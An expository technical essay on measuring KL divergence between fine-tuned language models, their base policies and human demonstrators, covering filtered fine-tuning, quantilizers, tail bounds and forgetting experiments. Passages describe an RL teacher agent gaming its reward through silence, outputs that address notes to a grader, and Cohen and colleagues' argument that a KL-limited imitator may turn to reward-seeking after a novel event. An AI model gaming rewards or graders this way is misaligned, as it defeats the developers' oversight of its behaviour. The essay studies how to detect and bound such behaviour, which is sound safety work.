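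The theorem does not rule out accurate estimates that come without a guarantee, or guarantees that rest on assumptions about the demonstrators. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating mutual information as a difference between two entropies, each estimated from the loss of a model trained on the data. In a test with a true value of 106.3 nats, this gave 104.2, while six methods based on lower bounds gave between 4.9 and 62. The method does not carry over to KL(πθ‖πD), because it relies on each model scoring the kind of text it was trained on. Here a model of the demonstrators would have to score text from πθ, and the original problem is that its scores for such text can be wrong.

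A developer who wants to show that a model has stayed close to its human demonstrators needs an upper bound on KL(πθ‖πD), which is even harder to get. Some output that πθ occasionally gives may have a probability of one in a billion under πD, or zero. The demonstrations would look the same in both cases, but the KL divergence would be infinite in the second, so no finite upper bound can hold for every possible group of demonstrators.

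### The argument about learned imitators

Developers often limit KL(πθ‖π0) during reinforcement learning to keep a model's behaviour near that of trusted people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this can fail even with an ideal imitator. They first note that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the fine-tuned policy πθ and the demonstrators' policy πD can both be arbitrarily close to the base policy π0 while KL(πθ‖πD) is infinite. Their proof uses an action that the demonstrators never take and that the fine-tuned and base policies take with the same tiny probability.

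Their main theorem is about a Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

1. For every program that predicts the demonstrators, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event happens and then pursues high reward.
2. No demonstration from before the event can tell the two programs apart, so the imitator has to take the longer one seriously. If it is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
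3. A policy that follows the longer program therefore has a divergence of at most about Δ bits from the imitator, over its whole future.
4. Δ is small if short programs can describe the reward, the event and a number that combines the reward target with the imitator's probability for the history so far.

More demonstrations help only by using up the simple events that have never happened before, which raises the required Δ extremely slowly. To conclude that the resulting policy is dangerous, we must also assume that near-maximal reward is harmful, that the system is capable enough to find such a policy, and that the KL limit is loose enough to permit it.

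No real system performs this calculation. Cohen and colleagues reply that it formalises very careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry people whose systems come closer to that ideal. They also tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. A reinforcement-learning agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They capped the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and reliably earned half a point. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more silence. Another language model rated the original Mixtral's teaching above that of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

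Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher keeps saying nothing in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations (e^10 is about 22,000). They infer that the 10-nat agents are probably more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training text. This inference rests on a guess about πD, and it holds strictly only if the agents are silent in practically every conversation. If they were silent in half, a human rate of 1 in 22,000 would guarantee only 4.3 nats, and reaching 10 would require a rate of about 1 in 2 billion. The experiment is better evidence that a modest KL budget permits a simple, unhelpful behaviour than of how far the agents are from people. It also used reinforcement learning, which can search for such behaviour more directly than one round of filtering.

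One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrators gives it. If the models considered include the true demonstrators, then with high probability the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrators. The imitator's probabilities can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently for a language model, so the remedy remains untested.

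### What a developer can still check

Reviewers can recognise behaviour that no demonstrator would show, even though they cannot give its probability. They should read fresh outputs from the fine-tuned model, because the errors that filtering amplifies are easier to find there. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one note to the grader, they would have to read about 30,000 outputs from the base policy, 1,900 after one round of filtering, 116 after two and 6 after three.

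Sorting outputs by ln(πθ/π0) helps decide which to read first. On a single prompt, an exact filter gives every passing answer the same log-ratio, ln(1/w), so the ranking cannot separate good answers from notes. But across prompts, it puts first the outputs from prompts with the lowest acceptance rates, where filtering can amplify an error the most. If 90% of answers pass, the filter can raise the note's share only from 0.010% to 0.011%, but if 1 in 5,000 passes, the note can make up half of the filtered answers. An output with a log-ratio far above ln(1/w) is also worth reading, since the filter alone cannot explain it. Within an output, the log-ratios of individual tokens show where the model departed from the base policy, as the first silences did in the teaching experiment.

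Once reviewers have found a suspicious feature, they can count it in a fresh set of outputs and in demonstrations. Suppose it appears in 41% of the outputs and in none of 10,000 demonstrations. With 95% confidence, the demonstrators' rate is below 0.03%, so KL(πθ‖πD) is at least 2.6 nats, ignoring the uncertainty in the 41%. This is a lower bound because sorting outputs into two categories cannot increase a divergence. For a numerical feature such as a score, *Nonparametric Kullback-Liebler Divergence Estimation Using m-Spacing* (He and Song, 2021) estimates the divergence from the gaps between ordered observations. The method works for one continuous quantity at a time and assumes that the demonstrators' scores cover the whole range of the model's.

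The average of ln(π0/πθ) over held-out demonstrations estimates a lower bound on KL(πD‖πθ). This average is the rise in loss on those demonstrations since fine-tuning began. A large rise means the model has become less likely to write what people write, but a small rise does not rule out new behaviour that no person would show.

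## Why the fine-tuned model's divergence differs from the filter's cost

A filter that passes 1 answer in 16 has a nominal cost of 2.77 nats, but a model fine-tuned on the passing answers can diverge from the base policy by 1 nat or by 100 nats. The divergence is lower than the nominal cost when the model still gives failing answers, and higher when training also changes the model in ways unrelated to passing. These two effects can cancel, so a developer has to measure them separately.

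### Splitting the divergence into three parts

Take one prompt and a grader that always gives the same verdict on the same output. Let w be the probability that an output of the base policy passes, and a the probability that an output of the fine-tuned policy passes. Each policy's probability of a passing output is its probability of passing at all, times the probability of that output among its passing ones. The log-ratio of a passing output is therefore

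ln [πθ(y)/π0(y)] = ln(a/w) + ln [πθ(y | pass)/π0(y | pass)].

For a failing output, 1 − a and 1 − w take the place of a and w, and both policies are compared within the failing outputs. Averaging over outputs from the fine-tuned policy gives

KL(πθ‖π0) = d(a‖w) + a × D_pass + (1 − a) × D_fail,

where d(a‖w) = a ln(a/w) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − w)].

The term d(a‖w) is the KL divergence between two pass/fail distributions with pass probabilities a and w, so it measures only the change in how often the model's outputs pass. D_pass is the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model's passing outputs from the base policy's passing outputs, and D_fail is the same for failing outputs. Both measure drift, which is change in the relative probabilities of outputs with the same verdict. The exact filtered policy has a = 1 and no drift, so its KL divergence from the base policy is ln(1/w).

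For the 1-in-16 filter, with equal drift among passing and failing outputs, the formula gives:

| Share of outputs that pass | Drift, nats | Total KL, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2.77 |
| 99% | 0 | 2.69 |
| 60% | 0 | 1.02 |
| 60% | 1.76 | 2.77 |
| 60% | 3 | 4.02 |
| 100% | 97.2 | 100 |

The model in the fourth row has exactly the filter's nominal divergence, even though it fails 40% of the time. So a match between the two figures is not evidence that the model has learned the filter.

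Drift is never negative, so d(a‖w) can't exceed the total divergence. A model's divergence therefore limits its pass rate. With w = 1/16 and a measured divergence of 1.5 nats, the pass rate is at most 74%. If the grader passes 90% of the model's outputs, at least one of the measurements is wrong.

### Estimating each part

The developer draws fresh outputs from the fine-tuned policy, computes each log-ratio, and runs the filter on the same outputs. The base policy's acceptance rate w is known, at least approximately, from the filtering stage. The average log-ratio of the passing outputs, minus ln(a/w), estimates D_pass. The average log-ratio of the failing outputs, minus ln[(1 − a)/(1 − w)], estimates D_fail.

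Suppose that 600 of 1,000 outputs pass, with an average log-ratio of 3.0 nats, and that the other 400 have an average of −0.5. The calculation is:

- pass rate: d(0.6‖1/16) = 1.02 nats
- drift among passing outputs: 3.0 − ln(9.6) = 0.74, which contributes 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.44 nats
- drift among failing outputs: −0.5 − ln(0.427) = 0.35, which contributes 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 nats.

The total is 1.60 nats, which is also the plain average of all 1,000 log-ratios. The two match whatever value of w the developer uses, so an error in w only changes how the total is divided among its parts. For example, using 0.05 instead of 0.0625 would lower the estimated drift among passing outputs by 0.22 nats.

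The split requires the log-ratio estimator k1. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator gives the right total, but its average over passing outputs alone is generally wrong, because whether an output passes depends on the tokens sampled. In the two-token example from the section on the chain rule, fine-tuning raises the probability of starting with A from 0.5 to 0.9. If the filter passes every output that starts with A, the log-ratio of these outputs is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 nats, so there is no drift among them. The exact next-token divergences for the same outputs sum to 0.368 nats, which would give a drift of −0.22 nats, but drift cannot be negative.

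With many prompts, the developer should compute the split for each prompt and then average the results. Pooling the pass rates first makes the pass-rate term too small and the drift too large. In the two-prompt example from the section on nominal costs, pooling would make 0.51 of the 1.20 nats look like drift, even for a model that matched the filter exactly. But computing the split for each prompt takes several outputs per prompt, and with M outputs the pass-rate term is too high by about 1/(2M) nats on average. With ten outputs, that error is about 0.05 nats, which is usually smaller than the error from pooling. Grouping prompts with similar acceptance rates is a reasonable compromise.

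### Why the divergence can fall short

A model that always passes the filter has a divergence of at least ln(1/w), so if the divergence on a prompt is lower, the model sometimes fails there. With a 60% pass rate and no drift, the divergence is 1.75 nats below this bound.

#### Too little training

The training signal weakens as the model improves. To see how quickly, suppose that training adjusts a single number, the log-odds of passing, by gradient descent on the loss −ln a. The gradient has size 1 − a, so each step is nearly proportional to the remaining failure rate. Starting from a pass rate of 1/16 with a learning rate of 0.01, the model makes the following progress:

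| Steps | Pass rate | KL(πθ‖π0), nats |
|---|---|---|
| about 450 | 60% | 1.02 |
| about 1,400 | 90% | 2.18 |
| about 11,000 | 99% | 2.69 |

Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps. Real networks have billions of parameters and more complex optimisers, so these numbers don't apply to them, but the slow approach to 100% is typical of this loss.

A developer also can't easily tell from the loss that the model is still far from the filter. At a pass rate of 90%, a model without drift could lower its loss by only another 0.105 nats per answer. If a typical answer has a loss of 100 nats, that is about 0.1%, so the developer might well stop training.

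#### Limited capacity

The filtered policy multiplies each next-token probability by w(sv)/w(s), the factor by which that token changes the chance of eventually passing. To imitate this policy, the network has to predict which tokens lead to passing answers. A small model may be unable to do that for difficult problems, and so may a large one if the developer trains only a few added parameters.

In an extreme case, the grader runs each answer through a scrambling function and passes it if the result begins with four zero bits. About 1 answer in 16 passes, so the nominal cost is 2.77 nats, as for any other filter with this acceptance rate. But a network is unlikely to learn the scrambling function from examples, so the pass rate on new prompts would stay at 1/16. If the model learned nothing else from the data, its divergence would be zero.

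#### No examples of failure

Maximum-likelihood training raises the probability of passing answers but does not directly penalize failing ones. Failing answers lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to one, and some may even gain. A correct proof and a proof with one wrong sign can share 199 of their 200 tokens, so training on the correct proof also makes most of the incorrect one more likely. The model must learn the difference from a single token, which contributes a tiny part of the loss.

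Reinforcement learning can directly lower the probability of a bad answer. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning lacks this mechanism, but their comparison suggests the mechanism isn't essential. They tested a method that repeatedly samples from the current model and trains only on the correct answers, and it behaved much like reinforcement learning with negative examples. Fresh sampling gives the filter another chance to remove the remaining failures, whereas a single round of fine-tuning keeps using the same passing answers.

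### Why the divergence can exceed the nominal cost

Drift has no upper limit. If it is 3 nats among passing outputs and 3 nats among failing outputs, the model that passes 60% of the time has a divergence of 1.02 + 3 = 4.02 nats. This is 1.25 nats above the nominal cost, even though the model passes less often than the filtered policy.

#### Memorisation

Suppose the training set has one passing answer per prompt and the model learns to repeat it every time. Its divergence from the base policy is then −ln π0(y), the surprisal of that answer. For example, a 200-token answer with an average surprisal of 0.5 nats per token has a total surprisal of 100 nats. Because the model always passes, 2.77 nats of this come from the pass rate and 97.2 from drift.

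Occasional repetition is enough to produce a large excess. The following figures are for a model that repeats the 100-nat answer some of the time and otherwise follows the filtered policy exactly:

| Share of outputs that repeat the training answer | KL(πθ‖π0), nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 |
| 1% | 3.69 |
| 10% | 12.2 |
| 50% | 50.7 |
| 100% | 100 |

Collecting more answers per prompt does little to reduce the divergence if the model memorises them all. If each answer has a log-probability of −100 nats under the original model, a fine-tuned model that repeats 16 of them equally often has a divergence of 100 − ln 16 = 97.2 nats. But having more answers also makes each one harder to memorise, so the network is more likely to learn what they have in common.

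*TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the usual signs of overfitting in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems with one reference solution each. Over 5,000 steps, the training loss fell from 1.85 to 0.04. The loss on held-out solutions fell from 1.88 to 0.44 in the first 1,000 steps, then rose to 0.98. If these losses are averages in nats per token, a 200-token training solution would still have a probability of only about e^(−8), or 1 in 3,000, at the end of training, so the model would follow the reference solutions closely but rarely reproduce a whole one.

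Khan and colleagues also sampled many answers to each problem and measured the entropy of the final answers, which is low when the model keeps giving the same one. Fine-tuning lowered it from 2.45 to 0.85. Part of this drop comes from selection, because a model that is right more often gives fewer different wrong answers. But a model trained by reinforcement learning reached about the same accuracy with an entropy of 1.35, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the loss of variety. They attribute the loss to training on a single reference solution, which doesn't encourage other valid ones.

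A memorised answer appears only in response to its own prompt, so the developer can detect memorisation by measuring drift on training prompts and on similar held-out prompts. Much larger drift on the training prompts suggests memorised answers, while drift of the same size on both has some other cause.

#### Answers from another model or a person

The nominal cost is calculated as if the passing answers came from the base policy. If a stronger model wrote them, fine-tuning moves the policy towards that model's style. If the stronger model passes 90% of the time, the filtered answers diverge from its outputs by only 0.105 nats, but this figure does not measure how far those outputs are from the base policy. A style difference of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 25 nats over a 500-token answer.

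Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task to study this effect, in which a network sees a handwritten digit and any label of the same parity counts as correct. For an image of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all right. If the base policy gives all ten labels equal probability, filtering its outputs produces the five even labels equally often, with a divergence of ln 2 = 0.69 nats. An annotator who labels every even digit "0" is also always right, but a model that learns this habit has a divergence of ln 10 = 2.30 nats. If the base policy had given "0" a probability of 1 in 1,000, the divergence would be 6.91 nats. The grader's verdicts are the same for both solutions, and the annotator's habits can be arbitrarily unlikely under the base policy.

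Developers sometimes introduce foreign text without thinking of it as a new source, such as when a person corrects failing answers or another model tidies up passing ones. Before training, the developer can compare the average surprisal of the training answers under the base policy with that of fresh passing answers sampled from it. If the training answers have a much higher average, they did not come from πF.

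#### Incidental traits of the accepted answers

Passing answers often share traits that the grader never checks. They may be shorter than failing ones, or more often include a worked check of the result. If these traits are equally common in the exact filtered policy, they add nothing to ln(1/w), which already covers every difference between πF and π0. Any excess over ln(1/w) in the fine-tuned model's divergence must come from how the model generalises or how the developer built the dataset.

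For instance, suppose 80% of the base policy's passing answers include a worked check, but only 20% of its failing ones do. The fine-tuned model learns to include a check 80% of the time, even when the answer fails. The drift is zero among passing answers and 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln(1/4) = 0.83 nats among failing ones, which contributes 0.33 nats to the divergence if the model fails 40% of the time.

A small dataset also differs from πF by chance. If half of all passing answers to a prompt begin by restating the question, a sample of ten may easily contain seven that do. A model that reproduces the frequency of such a yes-or-no trait in m answers has an expected drift of about 1/(2m) nats. For ten answers that is 0.05 nats, so 100 independent traits would add 5 nats. Like memorisation, this drift is mainly a problem when the model learns details specific to each prompt. If it learns one frequency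 for all prompts, m is the size of the whole dataset and the drift nearly vanishes.

Removing duplicates changes the distribution systematically. Suppose one short answer makes up 90% of the passing probability and ten longer versions make up 1% each. After enough draws, the developer has all 11, and removing duplicates leaves one copy of each. A model that learns to give them equally often adds 1.80 nats of divergence to the filter's 2.77. Keeping the duplicates avoids this added divergence, though the developer may accept it if variety is part of the goal.

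#### Prompts outside the filtered set

All of a network's answers depend on the same parameters, so fine-tuning on mathematics also changes its answers to history questions. Nobody filtered the history answers, so their nominal cost is zero and all of the divergence on them is excess.

Side effects on other prompts can account for most of the divergence averaged over general prompts. If a tenth of the prompts resemble the filtered ones, with a nominal cost of 2.77 nats each, they contribute 0.28 nats to the average. A side effect of 0.5 nats on each of the other prompts adds 0.45 nats.

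In the MATH experiment, the model's accuracy on ARC-C, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 66.9% to 45.2%, although the training data contained only mathematics. If both accuracies describe answers sampled from the models, classifying each answer as right or wrong gives a lower bound on the divergence of d(0.452‖0.669) = 0.10 nats per question. The actual divergence may be much higher, but a drop in accuracy this large requires only 0.10 nats.

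#### Repeated rounds

Some developers filter the fine-tuned model's own outputs and train again. If the pass/fail filter stays the same and there is no drift, this only removes the shortfall. A model that passes 60% of the time needs ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats of further selection, and its passing answers have the same distribution as the base policy's, so the target is still πF. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a related result for a pass/fail reward. Each round filters the current policy and then fits the closest policy the model can represent. Under certain conditions, including one on the shape of the set of representable policies, the process converges to the policy nearest the base among the representable policies that always pass. Real networks do not meet these conditions exactly, and the theorem does not account for finite-sample error.

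Those errors accumulate because each round starts from the previous model's quirks. Suppose the developer keeps ten passing answers to a prompt in each round, and the model exactly reproduces how often they have some trait irrelevant to the filter. At first, half the answers have the trait, and two random answers differ in it 50% of the time. Each round reduces that chance by a tenth on average, leaving 17% after ten rounds. Eventually all the answers have the trait or none do, and this trait alone contributes ln 2 = 0.69 nats to the divergence from the base policy. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift. Larger samples slow it down, and so does starting every round of training from the base policy's weights, although the data still come from the latest model.

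When each round raises the standard, the divergence from the original base policy adds up across rounds. After three rounds that each keep the best sixteenth of the current model's outputs, the exact final policy is 8.32 nats from the base policy. The last round's acceptance rate accounts for 2.77 of those nats, and the other 5.55 come from selection in the earlier rounds. The right comparison for the final policy's divergence is therefore the sum over all three rounds.

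### Equal KL does not mean equal safety

As the grader-note example showed, an exact filter that passes a fraction w of samples can make an output at most 1/w times as likely. KL divergence alone does not guarantee this limit. A filter that passes 1 in 16 samples can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to at most 16 in a million, while a fine-tuned model with the same KL divergence of 2.77 nats could produce it about 24% of the time.

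#### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper *Quantilizers* builds a proposal for safer AI systems on this limit. Taylor was concerned that a system that maximises an imperfect measure of success may choose an extreme action that scores well and does great harm. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions of a trusted base distribution by the measure and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their base probabilities. An exact filter that passes the top sixteenth of the base policy's outputs is a quantilizer with q = 1/16.

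MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, summarises the main guarantee. The expected harm from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most ten times the expected harm from the base distribution, and for q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. The proof takes one line. Let c(y) be the harm from output y, which is never negative. Since the quantilizer's probability of y is at most π0(y)/q,

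expected harm ≤ Σ [π0(y)/q] × c(y) = (1/q) × expected harm under π0.

The developer doesn't need to know anything about c, including which outputs are harmful. Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that keep harm this low.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It can return an output only if at least one of its n draws produces it, so it makes no output more than n times as likely. Beirami and colleagues' formula for best-of-n probabilities gives the same limit. Best-of-16 and the 1-in-16 filter therefore share a limit of 16, although the nominal KL divergence is at most 1.84 nats for best-of-16 and exactly 2.77 nats for the filter.

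The guarantee helps little if the base distribution's expected harm is already large, because the filter can multiply that harm by up to 16. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a developer filters a ten-turn conversation one turn at a time, each turn can multiply a probability by up to 16, so the limit for the whole conversation is 16^10, about a trillion. Filtering complete conversations keeps the limit at 16.

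Taylor's guarantee is also weaker when actions can have benefits that the measure misses. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the guarantee to this case. Suppose the unmeasured effects, good and bad, average no worse than −0.1 over the demonstrations. If they are never positive, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 loses at most 1.6 through them. If they can be as high as +1, it can lose up to 16.6, because benefits in the other fifteen-sixteenths of the demonstrations may have offset, in the average, serious harm in the part that the filter keeps. If the benefits have no upper limit, there is no guarantee.

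Carey also tested the idea by cloning filtered demonstrations in three simple games, each with a flawed measure of success. The quantilizers beat reinforcement-learning agents, which exploited the flaws, but they clearly improved on plain imitation in only one game, and it was not the game for which the theory gave a guarantee. As he notes, the guarantee applies to the exact filtered distribution, while a cloned policy only approximates it. A fine-tuned language model also only approximates the filtered distribution, so the guarantee does not directly apply to it either.

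#### What a KL limit permits

The 24% comes from a model that makes one output much more likely and keeps the base policy's proportions among all the others. If the output's probability rises from ε to p, the divergence is d(p‖ε). The table gives the highest p for ε of one in a million, next to the highest probability that an exact filter with the same KL could give that output:

| KL, nats | Any model with this KL | Exact filter with this KL |
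|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 2.77 | 24% | 0.0016% |
| 6.91 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |

The difference arises because KL divergence averages the log-ratio over samples. At a divergence of 2.77 nats, the dangerous output is 240,000 times as likely as before fine-tuning, but its log-ratio is only 12.4 nats, and only a quarter of the samples have it.

In other cases, p is at most (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/ε). At 2.77 nats, this limit is 25% for a one-in-a-million output and 17% for one in a billion, so rarity gives little protection. At this divergence, an output's probability is guaranteed to be below 1% only if its base probability is below about 10^(−123). Many particular strings of text are that improbable, but few general kinds of behaviour are.

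Cohen and colleagues write that a KL constraint keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. These figures show that the claim holds only for extremely small base probabilities or very tight limits. Cohen and colleagues are right, though, that KL divergence is better for this purpose than total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same set of outputs. A total variation limit of 0.24 would let a model give a harmful output 24% of the time even if the base policy could never produce it, while any finite KL limit rules that out.

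A low divergence per token offers no extra protection either. In the silent-teacher experiment, described in the section on unknown demonstrators, Cohen and colleagues also tried longer conversations with the same total KL budget, which lowered the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents.

A model that always passes and has exactly the nominal divergence must be the filtered policy itself, as the section on nominal costs showed, so the limit of 16 applies and the worst case cannot occur. But if a model always passes and its divergence is only 0.5 nats above the nominal cost, it could raise the probability of a passing answer from one in a million to 6.8%.

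#### Measuring the tail of the log-ratios

To get closer to the filter's guarantee, the developer can report the distribution of the log-ratios as well as their average. Let δ be the probability that an output of the fine-tuned policy has a log-ratio above some threshold c. Then for any set B of outputs,

πθ(B) ≤ e^c × π0(B) + δ.

The proof divides B into the outputs below the threshold and those above it. The outputs below it are at most e^c times as likely as under the base policy, and those above it have a total probability of at most δ. The bound also holds for averages over prompts.

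Suppose that none of 10,000 fresh outputs has a log-ratio above 5 nats. Then, with 95% confidence, the probability δ of such an output is below 0.03%. A kind of output with a base probability of one in a million therefore has a probability of at most 148 × 0.000001 + 0.0003, or about 0.045%, under the fine-tuned policy. If the developer knew only that the KL is 2.77 nats, they could not rule out a probability of 24%. The measurement needs no new samples, because the developer has already computed every log-ratio for k1. The bound also covers harmful outputs that nobody has thought to look for.

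Long answers weaken the bound, because many small changes in wording can add up to a large log-ratio without changing what the answer does. If harmless answers often reach 15 nats, the threshold has to be higher than that, and e^15 is already over 3 million, so the bound is useless for a one-in-a-million output.

For a particular behaviour, the counting method from the previous section avoids this problem. The developer counts the behaviour in base outputs instead of in demonstrations and compares its increase in frequency with the filter's limit. Suppose it appears in none of 30,000 base outputs and in 1% of the fine-tuned model's. With 95% confidence, its base rate is below 1 in 10,000, so fine-tuning has made it at least 100 times as common. If the acceptance rate was at least 1/16 on every prompt, an exact filter could have made it at most 16 times as common, and the rest of the increase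 came from training.

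## What experiments on fine-tuned models have measured

Most published measurements of how far a fine-tuned model has moved come from research on forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and so does *Retaining by Doing*. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, studied models that learn new facts from documents. Gui and colleagues had a different aim, which was to train a model to imitate best-of-n. They all report a "KL", but not the same one:

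| Study | Direction | Sum or mean | Text and amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, digit test | Mainly KL(π0‖πθ), also KL(πθ‖π0) | No difference, since an output is one label | Images from the new task |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, language models | KL(π0‖πθ) | Not stated | Prompts from the new task, number of samples not stated |
| *Retaining by Doing* | KL(π0‖πθ) | Not stated, but the values are too large for means per token | 100 examples from the evaluation set |
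| Padmanabhan and colleagues | Not stated | Mean per token | The training documents |
| Gui and colleagues | KL(πθ‖π0) | Sum over the output | The trained model's answers to test prompts |

Only Gui and colleagues relied on the realised divergence, KL(πθ‖π0). The opposite direction, KL(π0‖πθ), is infinite for an exact filter, so nobody can compare its values with ln(1/w). The forgetting studies can still show which kinds of training move a model further.

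### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning at equal accuracy

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task they trained dozens of models with different learning rates and other settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty.

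The supervised models were trained on other models' answers. For mathematics, Shenfeld and colleagues sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, and kept one that reached the correct answer. This gave them a solution for 96% of the problems. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. The training data were therefore filtered, but they were not samples from πF.

After reinforcement learning, the models scored almost the same as before on six older benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but lowered scores on the older benchmarks, most sharply after training on mathematics. The researchers found the same contrast when they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry produced the same trade-off in larger models (Qwen with 7 and 14 billion parameters).

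On the chemistry task, the supervised models also had a clearly larger KL(π0‖πθ) than those trained with reinforcement learning at equal accuracy. Across the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in the estimates of divergence and accuracy. That is possible, but checking it requires knowing the estimator and the number of samples.

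### The digit test

The digit test, described in the previous section, avoids these measurement problems. The network gives a probability to each of ten labels, so the divergence for an image is a sum of ten terms and can be computed without sampling outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured forgetting by its accuracy on clothing. They had about 500 models per method, counting checkpoints saved during training.

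They tested many possible predictors of forgetting, fitting a quadratic function to each:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π0‖πθ) | 0.96 |
| KL(πθ‖π0) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in the weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Shenfeld and colleagues write that no other distance approached the predictive power of KL(π0‖πθ). That is too strong for the realised divergence, KL(πθ‖π0), which predicted forgetting almost as well in this test (0.93 against 0.96).

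The supervised runs used two arbitrary ways of labelling the digits. One labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The other labelled each even digit 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit 1 or 5. A network that learns such a habit moves further from the base policy than an exact filter requires, as the annotator example in the previous section showed. The two labellings led to different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting, but when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against divergence, the results for both fell on the same curve.

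#### Labels with the smallest possible divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for the labels that should cause the least forgetting. For each image, they computed the distribution closest to the base policy among those that are always right, and drew training labels from it. They measured closeness by KL(π0‖q), which is infinite for any q that never gives a wrong label, because the base policy sometimes does. If we leave out the infinite terms, πF minimizes the rest.

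These labels were therefore samples from the exact filtered policy. Training on them gave the best trade-off of any method tested, with less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So in this small setting, fine-tuning on filtered samples from the base policy worked as the theory of filtering predicts.

In a further test, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network on the outputs of one already trained with reinforcement learning. The student matched its teacher on both digits and clothing to within noise. Both experiments suggest that forgetting depends on the distribution a model learns, not on the algorithm used to train it, but the researchers ran them only on digits.

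### Own answers and fresh answers

To find out why reinforcement learning moved the language models less, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the chemistry task:

| Objective | Source of the answers | Does it use wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model, at every step | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The current model, at every step | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | GPT-4o, once | No |
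| SimPO, which contrasts good and bad answers | Other models, once | Yes |

1–0 Reinforce, mentioned in the previous section, trains only on the current model's correct answers, whereas ordinary filtered fine-tuning samples only once, from the base policy. Like GRPO, 1–0 Reinforce had a small divergence and little forgetting, while SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce used answers that were both the model's own and freshly sampled, and SimPO and supervised fine-tuning used answers that were neither, so the comparison can't show which property mattered.

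*Retaining by Doing* reports experiments on four Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The target tasks were IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and Countdown, which asks for an equation that combines given numbers into a target. For Self-SFT, the researchers drew five answers per prompt from the initial model, kept all the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. This is the usual form of filtered fine-tuning, and it caused severe forgetting. Iterative-SFT sampled and filtered new answers at the start of every pass. On IFEval and MMLU, it reached about the same accuracy as training on a larger model's answers, or higher, with little or no forgetting.

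Training on a model's own answers was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting, but refreshing those answers once per pass helped a great deal. Models trained on the answers that GRPO generated during its run performed slightly worse than GRPO itself and forgot slightly more. This resembles the student and teacher in the digit test, except that the answers here came from the whole run, not just the final model. The study reports no divergence for Iterative-SFT or for the models trained on GRPO's answers, so it is unknown whether a smaller divergence explains their better results.

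Some of the apparent protection may come from learning less. The study also tested plain REINFORCE, which with rewards of 1 and 0 makes essentially the same update as 1–0 Reinforce. On Countdown, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 7.5 points with REINFORCE, compared with 60.4 with GRPO and 25.5 with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers. But slow learning can't explain the large difference on MMLU, where REINFORCE gained 8.6 points without any loss on the other tasks, while supervised fine-tuning gained 11.1 points and lost an average of 38.5 points on the other tasks.

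Padmanabhan and colleagues also had the initial model rephrase each news-style document in its own words, then trained on the rephrased versions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's IFEval score fell by 16.8 points, compared with 14.9 after training on the original documents. This is a weaker test because a rephrased document still contains facts that the model would not have written by itself.

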